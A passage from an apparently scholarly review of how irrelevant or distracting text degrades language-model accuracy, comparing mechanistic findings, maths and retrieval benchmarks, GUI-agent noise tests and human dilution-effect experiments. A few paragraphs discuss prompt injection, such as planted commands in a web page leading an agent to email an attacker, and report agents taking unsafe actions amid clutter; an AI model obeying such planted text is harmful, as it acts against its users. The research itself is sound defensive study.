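The school bus example is consistent with a presumption of relevance, since a writer who mentions yellow may be about to use it. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) notes that one could argue that leakage helps keep a text coherent. Another of Gonen and colleagues' examples is harder to explain that way. After reading that a woman had given a man "the green light" for a project, GPT-3.5 had him send out invitations in bright green envelopes. A reader who understood the idiom would know that the writer meant permission, not colour, but the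 literal associations of "green" still affected the output.

These results rule out the narrowest version of the deflationary view, in which only repetition matters. They are consistent with a broader version, in which a word also makes whatever the model associates with it more likely to appear in the output. This broader version explains the envelopes better than the rival view.

### Crowding out the question

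In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied why irrelevant text lowers the correct answer's logit. Putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1, though the added sentence names no other capital. They looked for attention heads that attended to irrelevant text while contributing less to the correct answer, and called them *intrusion heads*.

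When irrelevant text appears, these heads move some of their attention to it. The information they take from it promotes related words but has almost no direct effect on "Berlin". The answer loses support mainly because the heads now contribute less from the question, which makes sense because each head's attention weights must add up to one.

None of the 20 strongest intrusion heads were among the entrainment heads found earlier. This suggests that copying a distracting word and losing the right answer are partly different processes, though it doesn't prove that the two groups of heads are separate, because repeated searches for entrainment heads give different sets. Stopping about ten intrusion heads from reading the context recovered, on average, 57 per cent of the accuracy that four models had lost to distracting text, and kept most of the benefit of helpful context.

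Kukreja and colleagues found other attention heads that mostly avoid unrelated text. *AttnComp* (2025) reports that some heads in the middle layers of three models attend noticeably more to relevant evidence. Evidently, a model can distinguish useful text from useless text in one part of its computation while the useless text still lowers its accuracy through another part. This is good evidence against the idea that models treat everything in their context as relevant.

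### Larger models

Niu and colleagues tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters, and later studies report mixed results on how the effect changes with model size. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, tested seven Cerebras-GPT models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. As size increased, the gain in a random word's logit rose from 0.82 to 1.97, while the gain from a false sentence fell from 9.69 to 2.30. They suggest that larger models copy more readily but also get better at filtering out claims that conflict with what they learned in training. This filtering does not apply to a random word, because it makes no claim.

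Their false sentences contradicted the correct answer to the question, as in "The capital of Germany is Munich", while those used by Niu and colleagues were about a different subject. So the finding that bigger models resist falsehoods doesn't overturn the earlier finding that falsehoods distract more.

Liu and Chu tested 26 models of up to 72 billion parameters. In most settings, larger models were slightly less likely to repeat a sentence from the context. In the Qwen3 family, the average gain in log-probability per token for an opinion statement fell from 3.91 in the smallest model to 3.35 in the largest. For false statements, the effect instead grew slightly with size, contrary to the Cerebras-GPT result. The studies used different measures, which may explain the conflict. Sentences that were merely on a similar topic also gained more probability in larger models, which suggests that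 as models grow, the context's meaning influences the output more and its exact wording less.

Instruction tuning reduced the accuracy lost to distracting sentences but didn't eliminate it. Liu and Chu turned off Qwen3's thinking mode, so their results don't cover models that reason before answering. Such a model might identify a sentence as irrelevant and recover, or it might copy a distracting word into its reasoning and increase the word's influence on the output. The leading closed models are harder to study because outsiders can't disable their attention heads.

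### One habit at two levels

A defender of the inheritance view could accept all these measurements and reply that they show *how* a model presumes relevance. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of explanation. The computational level describes the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level the steps it takes, and the implementation level the parts that carry them out. The paper compares this to flight, where different birds solve the same aerodynamic problem with different patterns of flapping and soaring. Likewise, "what writers mention tends to matter later" could describe the problem, and entrainment heads could be part of the solution.

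*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) provides some evidence for this. It found that in English Wikipedia, the more often a word has already occurred in a passage, the more likely it is to occur again. Mention and later use are therefore correlated for single words too, so entrainment may be a crude form of the presumption of relevance. The result for random words doesn't refute this, because nothing in the model's input showed that researchers had picked "Promotion" at random.

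Two experiments could provide evidence against this reply. The most direct pairs a single random word with a notice about how it was selected. If a model understands the notice but the word's logit rises as much with it as without it, a presumption of relevance adds nothing to the explanation. Researchers could also switch off the entrainment heads and check whether the model still accepts false premises and grades useless passages as relevant. If it does, those errors have another source.

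A test that needs more compute would retrain a model on documents spliced together from unrelated sentences, so that mentioning something no longer predicts its later use. If the model inherited the presumption of relevance from its training data, the presumption should weaken. Any remaining pull would have to come from something else, such as the model's architecture. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) shows that such experiments are feasible. After researchers edited the training data and retrained a model, adding "Think duck duck goose" to maths problems produced 17 per cent accuracy, up from 6 per cent before the edit. "Think step by step" produced 15 per cent. A phrase's effect can evidently depend on what training has associated with it, even when its meaning doesn't help.

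### What the view predicts

If any text in context shifts a model's output, even random text should do so, though not always for the worse. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) found that inserting meaningless tokens between the system prompt and a maths question improved accuracy. When the tokens came at the end of the input, the model repeated them and got every problem wrong. A presumption of relevance does not obviously explain why their position matters so much.

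Repeating a word should also strengthen its effect on the output. A hotel page that mentions the exhibition centre six times should influence an agent more than one that mentions it once, even if all six mentions are in the same advert.

On this view, neither a notice about how a text was selected nor the voice it is written in should make much difference, provided the words stay the same. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) reports that a secret still influences a model's unrelated creative writing even when the model is told to hide it, which hints that notices may have little effect. But an instruction to hide something also draws attention to it, so a notice that a text is irrelevant might work better.

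This view explains planted commands least well. Entrainment can explain why an agent already writing an email might insert the attacker's address, which has just appeared in its context, but not why the agent would start an email while booking a hotel. If this low-level effect does contribute to such attacks, switching off entrainment or intrusion heads should lower the attack success rate, even when the command is worded as if the user wrote it.

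## What irrelevant text does to accuracy

An advert, or a stray sentence in a maths problem, usually contains no instructions and doesn't sound like the user, so role confusion can't easily explain any mistakes it causes. The other two views predict different results. If models presume relevance, on-topic text should mislead them more than off-topic text, and telling them they may ignore some of the text should help. If any text in context shifts the output, off-topic text should also cause mistakes, more text should usually cause more of them, and permission to ignore it should make little difference.

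### One extra sentence

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, ran the best-known early test, GSM-IC. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and inserted one irrelevant sentence just before the question. They built the sentences from templates and varied three properties:

- topic: for a problem about fairground rides, an on-topic sentence gave the distance somebody rides to the bus station, and an off-topic one gave somebody's shoe size;
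- names: the sentence was about either a relation of someone in the problem, such as "Jeanne's father", or a stranger;
- size of numbers: the number was either within a factor of ten of one in the problem or its solution, or well outside that range.

They checked by hand that the sentences were acceptable English and did not change the answers. They tested models on 4,000 of the 58,052 problems that the combinations produced.

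OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a 2022 model, solved 95 per cent of the original problems when it worked step by step after seeing one worked example. Adding an irrelevant sentence to each problem reduced this to 72.4 per cent. When the model first broke each problem into smaller questions, the irrelevant sentence reduced its accuracy from 94 to 77.5 per cent. Working step by step, it solved every version of only 6 of the 100 problems, though each problem had about 40 versions with different irrelevant sentences, and one wrong answer counted as a failure.

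Some of this loss may have little to do with irrelevance. Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one of their methods already solved, so the 95 per cent probably includes some lucky successes that any rewording would have turned into failures.

In one of their problems, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts her two months, and the question is how much she will spend on soap in a year. She needs six bars, so the answer is $48. The extra sentence mentions that her neighbour buys a new shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. The model tried three methods and got three wrong answers:

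- Working step by step, it multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96, as if each bar lasted one month.
- Breaking the problem into smaller questions, it first asked what Maria spends on soap every 10 months. It worked this out as $80, multiplied by 12 and answered $960.
- Writing a short program, it multiplied 2 by 12 to get 24 bars a year and answered $192.

Only the $960 answer uses the neighbour's 10 months. A model that treated the neighbour's shopping as relevant should have included it in the calculation, as that answer does. In the other two answers, the model seems to have misinterpreted the two months. This resembles the crowding out that Kukreja and colleagues found inside models, where irrelevant text weakens the contribution of the question.

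### Clauses that look useful

Most people would see at once that a neighbour's shampoo is irrelevant to Maria's soap. *DIMSUM* (2025), a paper on how text structure helps models solve problems, says that a sentence about somebody's shoe size makes a problem awkward or even incoherent, whereas real background information provides context.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024) used irrelevant clauses that fit in better with the rest of the problem. In its best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The correct total is 190, because the small kiwis still count. Llama-3-8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five and answered 185.

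Such clauses cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9 to 63.1 per cent, o1-mini's from 94.5 to 66.0 and o1-preview's from 92.7 to 77.4. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning. They also suggested that the problems in the models' training data contained only the information needed to solve them, an idea that is also part of the inheritance view.

The paper drew two statistical replies, both about a different result, that models do worse when only the names and numbers in a problem change. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) argues that the variation between versions is about what chance would produce, and that the new versions may be harder because their numbers are larger. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 open models and found a significant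 change in only 8, but did not test the irrelevant clauses. Neither objection would explain a 30-point loss in accuracy caused by adding an irrelevant clause.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests the clauses directly. Mirzadeh's team at Apple hadn't released their problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses in the same style, 945 of which were usable. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were tested on the new problems in March 2026, and their accuracy losses were close to the original ones. GPT-5.5 then classified 117 of the clauses as truly irrelevant. On problems with those clauses, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

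Some of the rejected clauses do change the answer, such as one saying that three of a basketball player's three-point baskets were actually worth two points each. It is harder to argue that others are ambiguous, such as a remark about what an item cost the month before. The clauses that were kept tend to have conditions that the problem doesn't meet, such as a discount that applies only to orders larger than the one in the problem.

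*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* concludes that the models made a reasonable inference, because there would be no reason to mention unusually small apricots if they didn't matter. This reasoning closely matches the presumption of relevance, which is fair in a school problem because somebody wrote every clause for the solver.

But the sorting can't show that the models were reasonable, because another model did it. If GPT-5.5 also presumes relevance, it will call a clause ambiguous in exactly the cases where other models tend to use it. Removing the ambiguous clauses would then remove the errors, even if a sensible person wouldn't have made them. A second sorting, by Claude Opus, kept 36 per cent of the clauses instead of 12 and also left no significant loss of accuracy, but it has the same weakness. A better test would have people both sort the clauses and solve the problems.

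### Models that reason before answering

A *reasoning model* writes out long working before it answers, which gives it a chance to identify useless sentences. *DAGGER* (2026) tested this with maths problems in Bangla. Distractors lowered the accuracy of reasoning models by 14.2 to 19.9 percentage points. The accuracy of ordinary models fell by as much as 40.7 points, from 53.7 to 13.0 per cent for Qwen 2.5 3B. Reasoning helped, but it took about five times as many tokens and didn't remove the problem. *BanglaMATH* (2025) gives examples in which Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 changed their working to include one irrelevant number.

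Models are better at ignoring irrelevant text when the task involves no calculation. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), most of the newer and larger models still inferred that Tweety the bird flies after reading the unrelated generalisation that whales swim. An extra number in a maths problem is harder to ignore because a solver can always use it in a calculation.

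Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, ran seven reasoning models on 11 tests, with and without distractors. The distractor was a random document, a random conversation between a user and a chatbot, or a *hard negative*, which is a passage that a model wrote to match the question without helping to answer it. The table gives the scores of three large models on Musique, a test of multi-step questions, and on the 2025 AIME, an American maths competition.

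| Test and model | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musique, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| Musique, gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 69.4 | 64.3 |
| Musique, DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 72.3 | 67.2 |
| AIME, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| AIME, gpt-oss-120b | 93.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 | 76.0 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 41.4 |

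Every distractor lowered every score, but the size of the loss varied enormously. These models date from 2025, and their successors may do better.

The largest drop that Lee and colleagues highlight, up to 80 per cent, comes from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They averaged its 11 scores with the harmonic mean, which one very low score can drag down, and this model scored 0.8 on one of the tests with hard negatives. With an ordinary average, its drop would still be large, at about 45 per cent.

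### On topic and off topic

GSM-IC's breakdown bears most directly on whether topic matters. These are code-davinci-002's accuracies by type of extra sentence.

| Extra sentence | Step by step | Smaller questions first |
|---|---|---|
| On topic | 63.1% | 70.8% |
| Off topic | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| Names related to the problem | 68.3% | 77.0% |
| Unrelated names | 76.6% | 78.2% |
| Number of similar size | 70.2% | 77.2% |
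| Number of different size | 74.6% | 77.8% |

Whether the added sentence was on topic made the largest difference to accuracy, as the inheritance view predicts. Off-topic sentences also did harm, as the deflationary view predicts. Sentences like one about somebody's shoe size, in a problem about the price of a fairground ride, lowered the model's accuracy by about 14 points when it worked step by step.

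Some of the "on topic" sentences have little to do with the problem. The distance that Jeanne's father rides to the bus station is as unrelated to a Ferris wheel as his shoe size is. But the sentence about the distance shares the word "ride" with the problem, so the model may have been responding to familiar words, like the models that gave good relevance grades to random passages containing the query.

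*DAGGER* avoids some of this ambiguity by separating kinds of distractor. The most harmful kind gave quantities belonging to someone or something other than the subject of the question, and led to error rates of 46 to 94 per cent. In these errors, the models used the right sort of number but attributed it to the wrong person or thing.

In Lee and colleagues' tests, hard negatives usually did more harm than random text. On Musique, they lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy by 50 points, while a random document lowered it by only 2. But a hard negative may also suggest a wrong answer, and then the model has to judge whether the text is true as well as whether it is relevant. On the AIME, hard negatives did Gemini-2.5-Pro and gpt-oss-120b no more harm than random documents, but the competition has only 30 problems, so differences of a few points mean little.

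The same distinction undermines Lee and colleagues' claim that random text alone is enough to make models misaligned. They cite Gemini-2.5-Pro's fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on BBQ, a test of social bias, but in their results, 60.5 is the score with hard negatives. With a random document, the model scored 90.0.

They also grouped distractors by their similarity to the question. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer reasoning. Longer distractors didn't lead to longer reasoning, so the amount of text doesn't explain the effect. A reader who presumes relevance would also spend more effort on a passage that seems to have a point, but even a reader without that presumption would need longer to rule out a close match than an obvious mismatch.

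Lee and colleagues conclude from the pattern that extra reasoning lowers accuracy. The pattern doesn't show that, because a confusing distractor could cause both the long reasoning and the error. *DAGGER*'s comparison between kinds of model suggests that reasoning helps overall.

### Permission to ignore

Shi and colleagues also began the prompt with two sentences, an instruction to solve school maths problems and an instruction to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" in them. This raised code-davinci-002's accuracy from 72.4 to 77.8 per cent when it worked step by step, and from 77.5 to 80.6 per cent when it broke problems into smaller questions. These gains recovered about a quarter of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text with the first method and a fifth with the second. The maths instruction alone made no significant difference, so the gain came from the instruction about irrelevant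 information.

This supports the inheritance view. Students taking school tests assume they will need every number, and the instruction cancels that assumption. But the instruction may also have made the model more careful in general. Shi and colleagues can't rule that out, because they didn't compare it with a plain warning to read closely.

They found that a worked example could have the same effect. When the example contained an irrelevant sentence, about a girl with four peaches in a problem about apples, step-by-step accuracy rose from 72.4 to 76.8 per cent. Adding the instruction raised it only to 78.1 per cent. The small extra gain suggests that the example and the instruction taught the model much the same thing: that a problem may contain irrelevant information.

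Knowing that a problem contains irrelevant text doesn't tell a model which part is irrelevant. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B eight worked examples with inconsequential clauses, and its accuracy on new problems of that kind stayed the same. Phi-3's fell slightly. Peaches are easy to ignore in a sum about apples, but ignoring the detail that five kiwis are small requires working out that size doesn't affect the count.

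Lee and colleagues report that prompting rarely helped the reasoning models they tried it on, but their prompt was designed to help models find and combine information in a large collection of documents, which is different from giving them permission to ignore irrelevant text. The evidence that such permission helps therefore comes from 2022 models. Someone should repeat the test on current models and compare permission with a general warning.

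Taking the most common of several answers helped more than giving the model permission to ignore irrelevant text. When code-davinci-002 solved each problem 20 times step by step and gave its most common answer, it got 88.1 per cent right, compared with 96 per cent on the original problems. If it had firmly taken the extra sentence to be part of the problem, it should have made the same mistake in most of its attempts. For many problems, the extra sentence seems only to have made wrong answers somewhat more likely, which fits the deflationary view better.

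### More text, and text in the way

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) varies the amount of irrelevant material in artificial maths problems, but question answering is a more realistic case. Many systems retrieve documents for a model to answer from. Some of the retrieved documents, called distractor documents, match the question's words but don't contain the answer.

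In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) studied nanochat, a family of small models whose training text is public, so they could choose questions whose answers appeared in that text. They gave a model with 1.9 billion parameters about 200 words containing the answer, followed by equally long passages from distractor documents, and then the question. The share of correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, fell from 0.492 with no distractor to 0.447 with one, 0.422 with two and 0.378 with four.

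More irrelevant text did more harm, as the deflationary view predicts. The first distractor lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, and each later one lowered it by a little over 2. Competition for attention would produce a pattern like this. If a model divided its attention equally among the passages, the answer's share would fall from all of it to a half with one distractor, a third with two and a fifth with four, so the first distractor would cause the biggest drop.

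But each distractor also pushed the answer further from the question. Gu and colleagues tried other arrangements and found that the model did best when the answer was right next to the question and worst when it was between distractors. A passage's relevance doesn't depend on its position, so the order shouldn't affect accuracy if the model is only misjudging relevance. Some of the loss must come from difficulty in finding or retaining the needed fact.

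Another of their comparisons avoids that difficulty because the context contained no answer for the model to overlook. Without any passages, the model answered 22.6 per cent of the questions correctly from memory. Given only a distractor, it answered 19.4 per cent correctly, a drop of 3.2 percentage points. It may have taken a wrong answer from the distractor, or the distractor may have interfered with its memory. Nanochat is far weaker than the models behind commercial assistants, so these effects may differ in size for those models.

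Wrong answers can help distinguish the two kinds of failure. A model that answers 185 kiwis has used every needed fact correctly and then subtracted an irrelevant number, so it must have misjudged what mattered. The answer of $96 for Maria's soap comes from mishandling a needed fact and leaving the neighbour out of the calculation. Researchers who report only accuracy count both errors as distraction, although a better sense of relevance would prevent only the first.

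Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B attended much more to the distracting text when it got simple arithmetic problems wrong than when it got them right. This doesn't show whether the model treated the text as relevant or was merely distracted by it, because either would produce the same attention pattern.

### Agents at work

Agents have more opportunities to go wrong, because each mistake stays in the context for later steps. Lee and colleagues' tests include TauBench, in which a model uses tools to serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline.

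| Task and model | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| Shop, gpt-oss-120b | 67.8 | 56.9 | 32.2 | 25.4 |
| Shop, DeepSeek-R1 | 63.9 | 36.1 | 36.1 | 26.3 |
| Airline, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 52.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 44.0 |
| Airline, gpt-oss-120b | 49.2 | 40.2 | 32.0 | 34.0 |
| Airline, DeepSeek-R1 | 53.5 | 26.0 | 36.0 | 38.7 |

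Hard negatives reduced accuracy the most for all three models in the shop tasks, but for none of them in the airline tasks, where a random document hurt DeepSeek-R1's accuracy the most. Although the airline test is small, with about 50 tasks, these results don't support the idea that on-topic text is always worse for agents.

In the shop, an unrelated old conversation hurt Gemini-2.5-Pro and gpt-oss-120b far more than a random document did. Role confusion might explain this, because a chat history is full of user requests, and an agent could mistake an old one for a current one. But chats differ from documents in other ways too, and DeepSeek-R1 did equally badly with both.

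Lee and colleagues then gave reasoning models a retriever, a calculator and software for multi-step planning. These agents beat the plain models when there were no distractors but did worse when there were. The researchers suggest that agents trust tool output too much, that early mistakes feed into later plans, and that a confused agent keeps calling tools and collecting more irrelevant text. Only the first of these explanations involves something like a presumption of relevance.

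Ma and colleagues tested agents on the kind of screens that people use, with coupon pop-ups and similar clutter. According to *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), they found that both general-purpose and specialised agents were susceptible to the clutter, and that better perception of the screen didn't reliably help. An agent can apparently perceive the screen correctly and still follow the wrong part of it.

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 207 web and phone tasks, on clean screens and again with everyday noise such as pop-ups, adverts, delays, fake search bars and incoming calls. Six of the agents ran on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.8. An agent passed a task if it succeeded at least once in three attempts of up to ten steps each. All seven did worse with noise. The pass rate of the best agent, Self-Operating Computer, fell from 85.6 to 71.4 per cent, and WebVoyager's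 fell from 31.3 to 17.9 per cent.

Not all of this is distraction by irrelevant text. A pop-up can cover the button that the agent needs, and closing it uses up one of the ten steps, though people managed the noisy tasks within the same limit. Wu and colleagues' breakdown by type of noise helps a little:

- delays, interruptions and other problems of timing lowered the pass rate by 35.3 per cent of its clean value;
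- misleading, ambiguous or contradictory content lowered it by 26.7 per cent;
- controls that behaved unexpectedly lowered it by 23.1 per cent;
- changes to how the screen looked lowered it by 16.0 per cent.

Misleading content is the closest of these to the distractors in the other studies, and it harmed performance considerably. But timing did more harm, and a slow page doesn't lead an agent to presume that anything is relevant. *ENVS* (2026) describes a test that could better separate distraction from obstruction. While the agent works, a simulated second user takes notes or browses folders in other programs, which changes the screen but seldom obstructs the agent.

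Clutter also made agents less safe even without an attacker. Wu and colleagues listed in advance the unsafe actions and consequences for each task and had GPT-5.5 check for them. With clutter, the share of runs that avoided them fell from 98.6 to 78.6 per cent for Claude's agent and from 100 to 54.3 per cent for AppAgent, a phone agent.

AppAgent and another phone agent, Mobile-Agent-E, both ran on GPT-5.5, and each completed 14 of the 35 phone tasks on clean screens. With noise, Mobile-Agent-E completed 9 and AppAgent completed 3. Because both agents used the same model, most of that gap probably comes from the surrounding software, which controls how the screen is described to the model and what actions the model can take next. A theory about what models presume would not predict this difference.

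## Whether people and models discount text by its source

If readers presume that a text is relevant because they think an author chose the words for them, they should give the same words less weight once they learn that nobody did. Psychologists tested this prediction on people long before today's language models existed. The closest experiments on models vary the speaker's motives instead, and their results seem at first to contradict the prediction.

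### Engineers, lawyers and a computer

In 1973 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people short descriptions of men from a pool of 100 engineers and lawyers. One described a careful, conservative man who liked carpentry and mathematical puzzles. People thought he was probably an engineer, and it made no difference whether the pool held 30 engineers or 70. The result became a classic example of people neglecting *base rates*, in this case the proportions in the pool.

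In *Base-rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation*, Schwarz, Strack and colleagues (1991) argued that the instructions had encouraged the mistake. Participants read that psychologists had interviewed and tested the men, and that experts had judged the same descriptions very accurately. Someone who assumes the psychologists had a reason for what they wrote will naturally rely on the descriptions.

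Schwarz and colleagues therefore asked 44 German students about "Hans K.", who had much the same habits and came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Some students read that a person had written the description, and others that a computer had picked the sentences at random from a file on him. The file came from the same kind of expert as the written description, so the random selection removed the assurance that somebody had chosen the sentences as informative without giving students a new reason to doubt that they were true.

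The task also had two framings. In the psychology framing, students were told that psychologists had gathered the information and that psychologists were good at the task. In the statistics framing, they were told that unspecified "researchers" had gathered it and that statisticians were good at the task. That made four groups of 11 students. Their average estimates of the probability that Hans K. was an engineer were as follows.

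| Framing | Written by a person | Drawn at random by a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 76% | 40% |
| Statistics | 55% | 74% |

In the psychology framing, students relied on the description far less when they thought a computer had picked the sentences. Their average estimate was 36 points lower, and only 10 points above the 30 per cent expected from the pool alone. The groups had only 11 students each, but a difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p < 0.005).

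In the statistics framing, the random sentences had more influence, though that difference could well be chance (p = 0.10). Schwarz and colleagues suggest that students who were thinking about statistics took a random sample to be representative of the whole file. That is reasonable, because a person who selects sentences may slant the picture. If so, telling readers "nobody chose this" won't always lower a text's influence. This explanation also makes the theory harder to refute, because Schwarz and colleagues had said that their prediction for this framing was unclear, so either result would have fitted.

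The two versions also differed in layout, with the person's description typed as a paragraph and the computer's presented as a printout with each sentence on its own numbered line. A numbered list may give a weaker impression of a man than a paragraph does. Layout alone can't explain the results, since the same printout went with higher estimates in the statistics framing, but it may have contributed.

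In a second experiment, 48 American students estimated the chance that the puzzle-lover was an engineer. The average estimate was 73 per cent among students who judged him and another man from the same pool, 62 per cent among those who judged only him, and 51 per cent among those who judged him twice, as a member of two different pools. Schwarz and colleagues conclude that people also work out what they are supposed to use from what the experimenter varies. This is a problem for anyone who tests a model by repeatedly changing one detail in the same conversation.

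Doubt about the communicator also affects how people interpret units of measurement. Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, found that consumers considered an estimate more precise when it came in finer units, such as days instead of years. The effect disappeared when consumers had reason to doubt that the communicator was following the usual norms of conversation.

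### The dilution effect

The *dilution effect* is the tendency of irrelevant information to weaken the influence of relevant information on a judgement. In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) describe an early demonstration in which people predicted students' grades. They predicted very different grades for a student who studied 3 hours a week and one who studied 31, but their predictions moved towards the average when they also learned something irrelevant, such as how many plants the student kept.

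Richard Nisbett and his colleagues, who ran that study in 1981, thought people were judging by resemblance. A student who hardly studies fits the stereotype of a student with poor grades, but fits it less well if the student also keeps plants and plays tennis. If this explanation is right, the extra details should have the same effect no matter who mentioned them or why.

Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, argued that part of the effect comes from the ordinary rules of conversation. Readers presume that the plants matter because the experimenter mentioned them, and may hedge if they can't see how. Igou and Bless gave people good or bad news about a product, and irrelevant details diluted its effect as usual. But when the researchers undermined the conversational rules by first having half of the participants read that some of the information might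 not be relevant to their task, they found no dilution in that group.

However, the warning may simply have made readers more careful. Shi and colleagues told a model that it could ignore irrelevant information, which may have had the same effect on the model.

Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed the data and found weak support at best for the conversational explanation. A meta-analysis of earlier studies suggested that dilution happens whether or not conversational norms apply. A new experiment with 224 participants found no support for the conversational explanation, and only people with a strong personal need for structure showed the effect. Igou (2007), in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect*, defended the original result and criticised this motivational alternative. Kemmelmeier rejected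 the objections in a reply, *Is Diagnostic Evidence on the Dilution Effect Weakened When Nondiagnostic Objections Are Added?* (2007), but granted that nobody had settled how people's motivation to think carefully affects dilution.

### Witnesses in place of an experimenter

Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, tried to present irrelevant details as coming from someone other than the experimenter. Participants read about a killing in Paris and estimated how likely it was that the accused, Siem, had assaulted the victim. They then read that Siem had repeatedly threatened the victim. Half of them also read that Siem took long strides and wore brightly coloured clothes. Some participants received all this from named witnesses, while others received it as information added to the initial enquiry. If people use irrelevant details only because an experimenter chose them, the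 details should affect their estimates less when a witness supplies them.

Among the 185 participants whose answers counted, the irrelevant details about strides and clothes had a significant effect overall, and the effect was no weaker in the witness version. The threats alone raised the average belief in guilt by 7 points with witnesses and 9 points without. When participants also learned about the strides and clothes, belief fell by 1 point with witnesses and rose by only 5 without.

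This counts against a simple conversational explanation, but participants still had reason to assume the testimony was relevant. They knew the researchers had made the case much shorter, so somebody had presumably decided that the bright clothes were worth keeping. Courts don't usually hear witnesses at random, either. The irrelevant testimony also came from a drug user with a serious personality disorder, while a respected social worker reported the threats. A jury might trust a prosecution less if it relied on both.

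Some participants in a second study reasoned this way. One wrote that the prosecution may lose credibility by putting someone on the stand who has nothing substantive to say, which is a fairly good inference from the choice of testimony. Jurors who expect a prosecutor to offer the most relevant evidence available may hear a remark about clothes and wonder whether there is anything stronger. Dilution could then result from a more sophisticated presumption of relevance, even if jurors find no meaning in the clothes.

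The second study also swapped the witnesses. When the social worker reported the threats and the unreliable witness described the clothes, participants expected the extra testimony to lower a jury's belief in guilt from about 72 to 64 per cent. When the witnesses changed places, there was no significant dilution. Madsen and colleagues take this to mean that dilution depends on who supplies the irrelevant information. But after the swap, the unreliable witness reported the threats, and this testimony had itself lowered belief in guilt from 64 to 56 per cent, so there was no persuasive evidence to dilute.

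### What remains disputed

Other findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that conversation causes dilution. In *Consumers' Beliefs about Product Benefits*, Meyvis and Janiszewski (2002) found that irrelevant details weakened consumers' belief in a product even after they had acknowledged that the details were irrelevant. They suggest that shoppers look for signs that a product will do what they want, and count everything else as a failure to confirm it. In *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* (2000), Peters and Rothbart argue that the direction of the effect depends on whether the added details make a person seem more or less typical of a group.

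Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2020), in *A dilution effect without dilution*, found dilution in five experiments but question whether irrelevant evidence causes it. They traced the effect to the comparison condition, in which people see only one piece of evidence and misjudge what the missing piece implies. *The Moral Dilution Effect* (2025) still explains dilution by resemblance. It reports four studies with 2,535 participants in which irrelevant details made people's judgements of both good and bad characters less extreme, and attributes this to a weaker match with the typical good or bad person.

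Dilution probably doesn't need a presumption of relevance, though such a presumption may add to it. The disagreement is also a reason for caution about models, because a model that gives worse answers after reading an irrelevant sentence could be making any of these mistakes, including the ones that have nothing to do with an author.

Psychologists also don't agree on how a notice about random selection affects the reader. In an online discussion of Igou's *Judgments and decisions based on attempts to disambiguate the given information*, Igou and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier considered two possibilities. The notice may change how people interpret the conversation. Or people may understand the words as before, but the notice gives them a justification for ignoring irrelevant details that they would otherwise find hard to ignore without one.

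Tetlock and Boettger's experiment fits the second possibility. They told 160 students that they might not find the information useful and could predict an average grade. Students who expected to have to justify their predictions still diluted them more than students who didn't. Expecting to justify their predictions made students use more of the information, both useful and useless, without making them better at telling the two apart.

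### Advice and spied answers

*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed tests of whether models discount text based on its source. The tests cover *motivational vigilance*, the part of epistemic vigilance that concerns a speaker's intentions and incentives.

The first experiment was a guessing game adapted from an experiment on people. Two players see pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimate how many more blue circles there are than yellow. The first player's pictures are fairly clear, and the second player sees noisier versions with the same answers. After guessing, the second player sees a number from the first and may revise. The number is either advice the first player chose to give or the first player's actual answer, which the second player has "spied".

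GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both moved further towards spied answers than towards advice, as people had. Both models also moved further when the players shared the reward rather than competed for it. The preference for spied answers persisted when the researchers used other shapes and colours.

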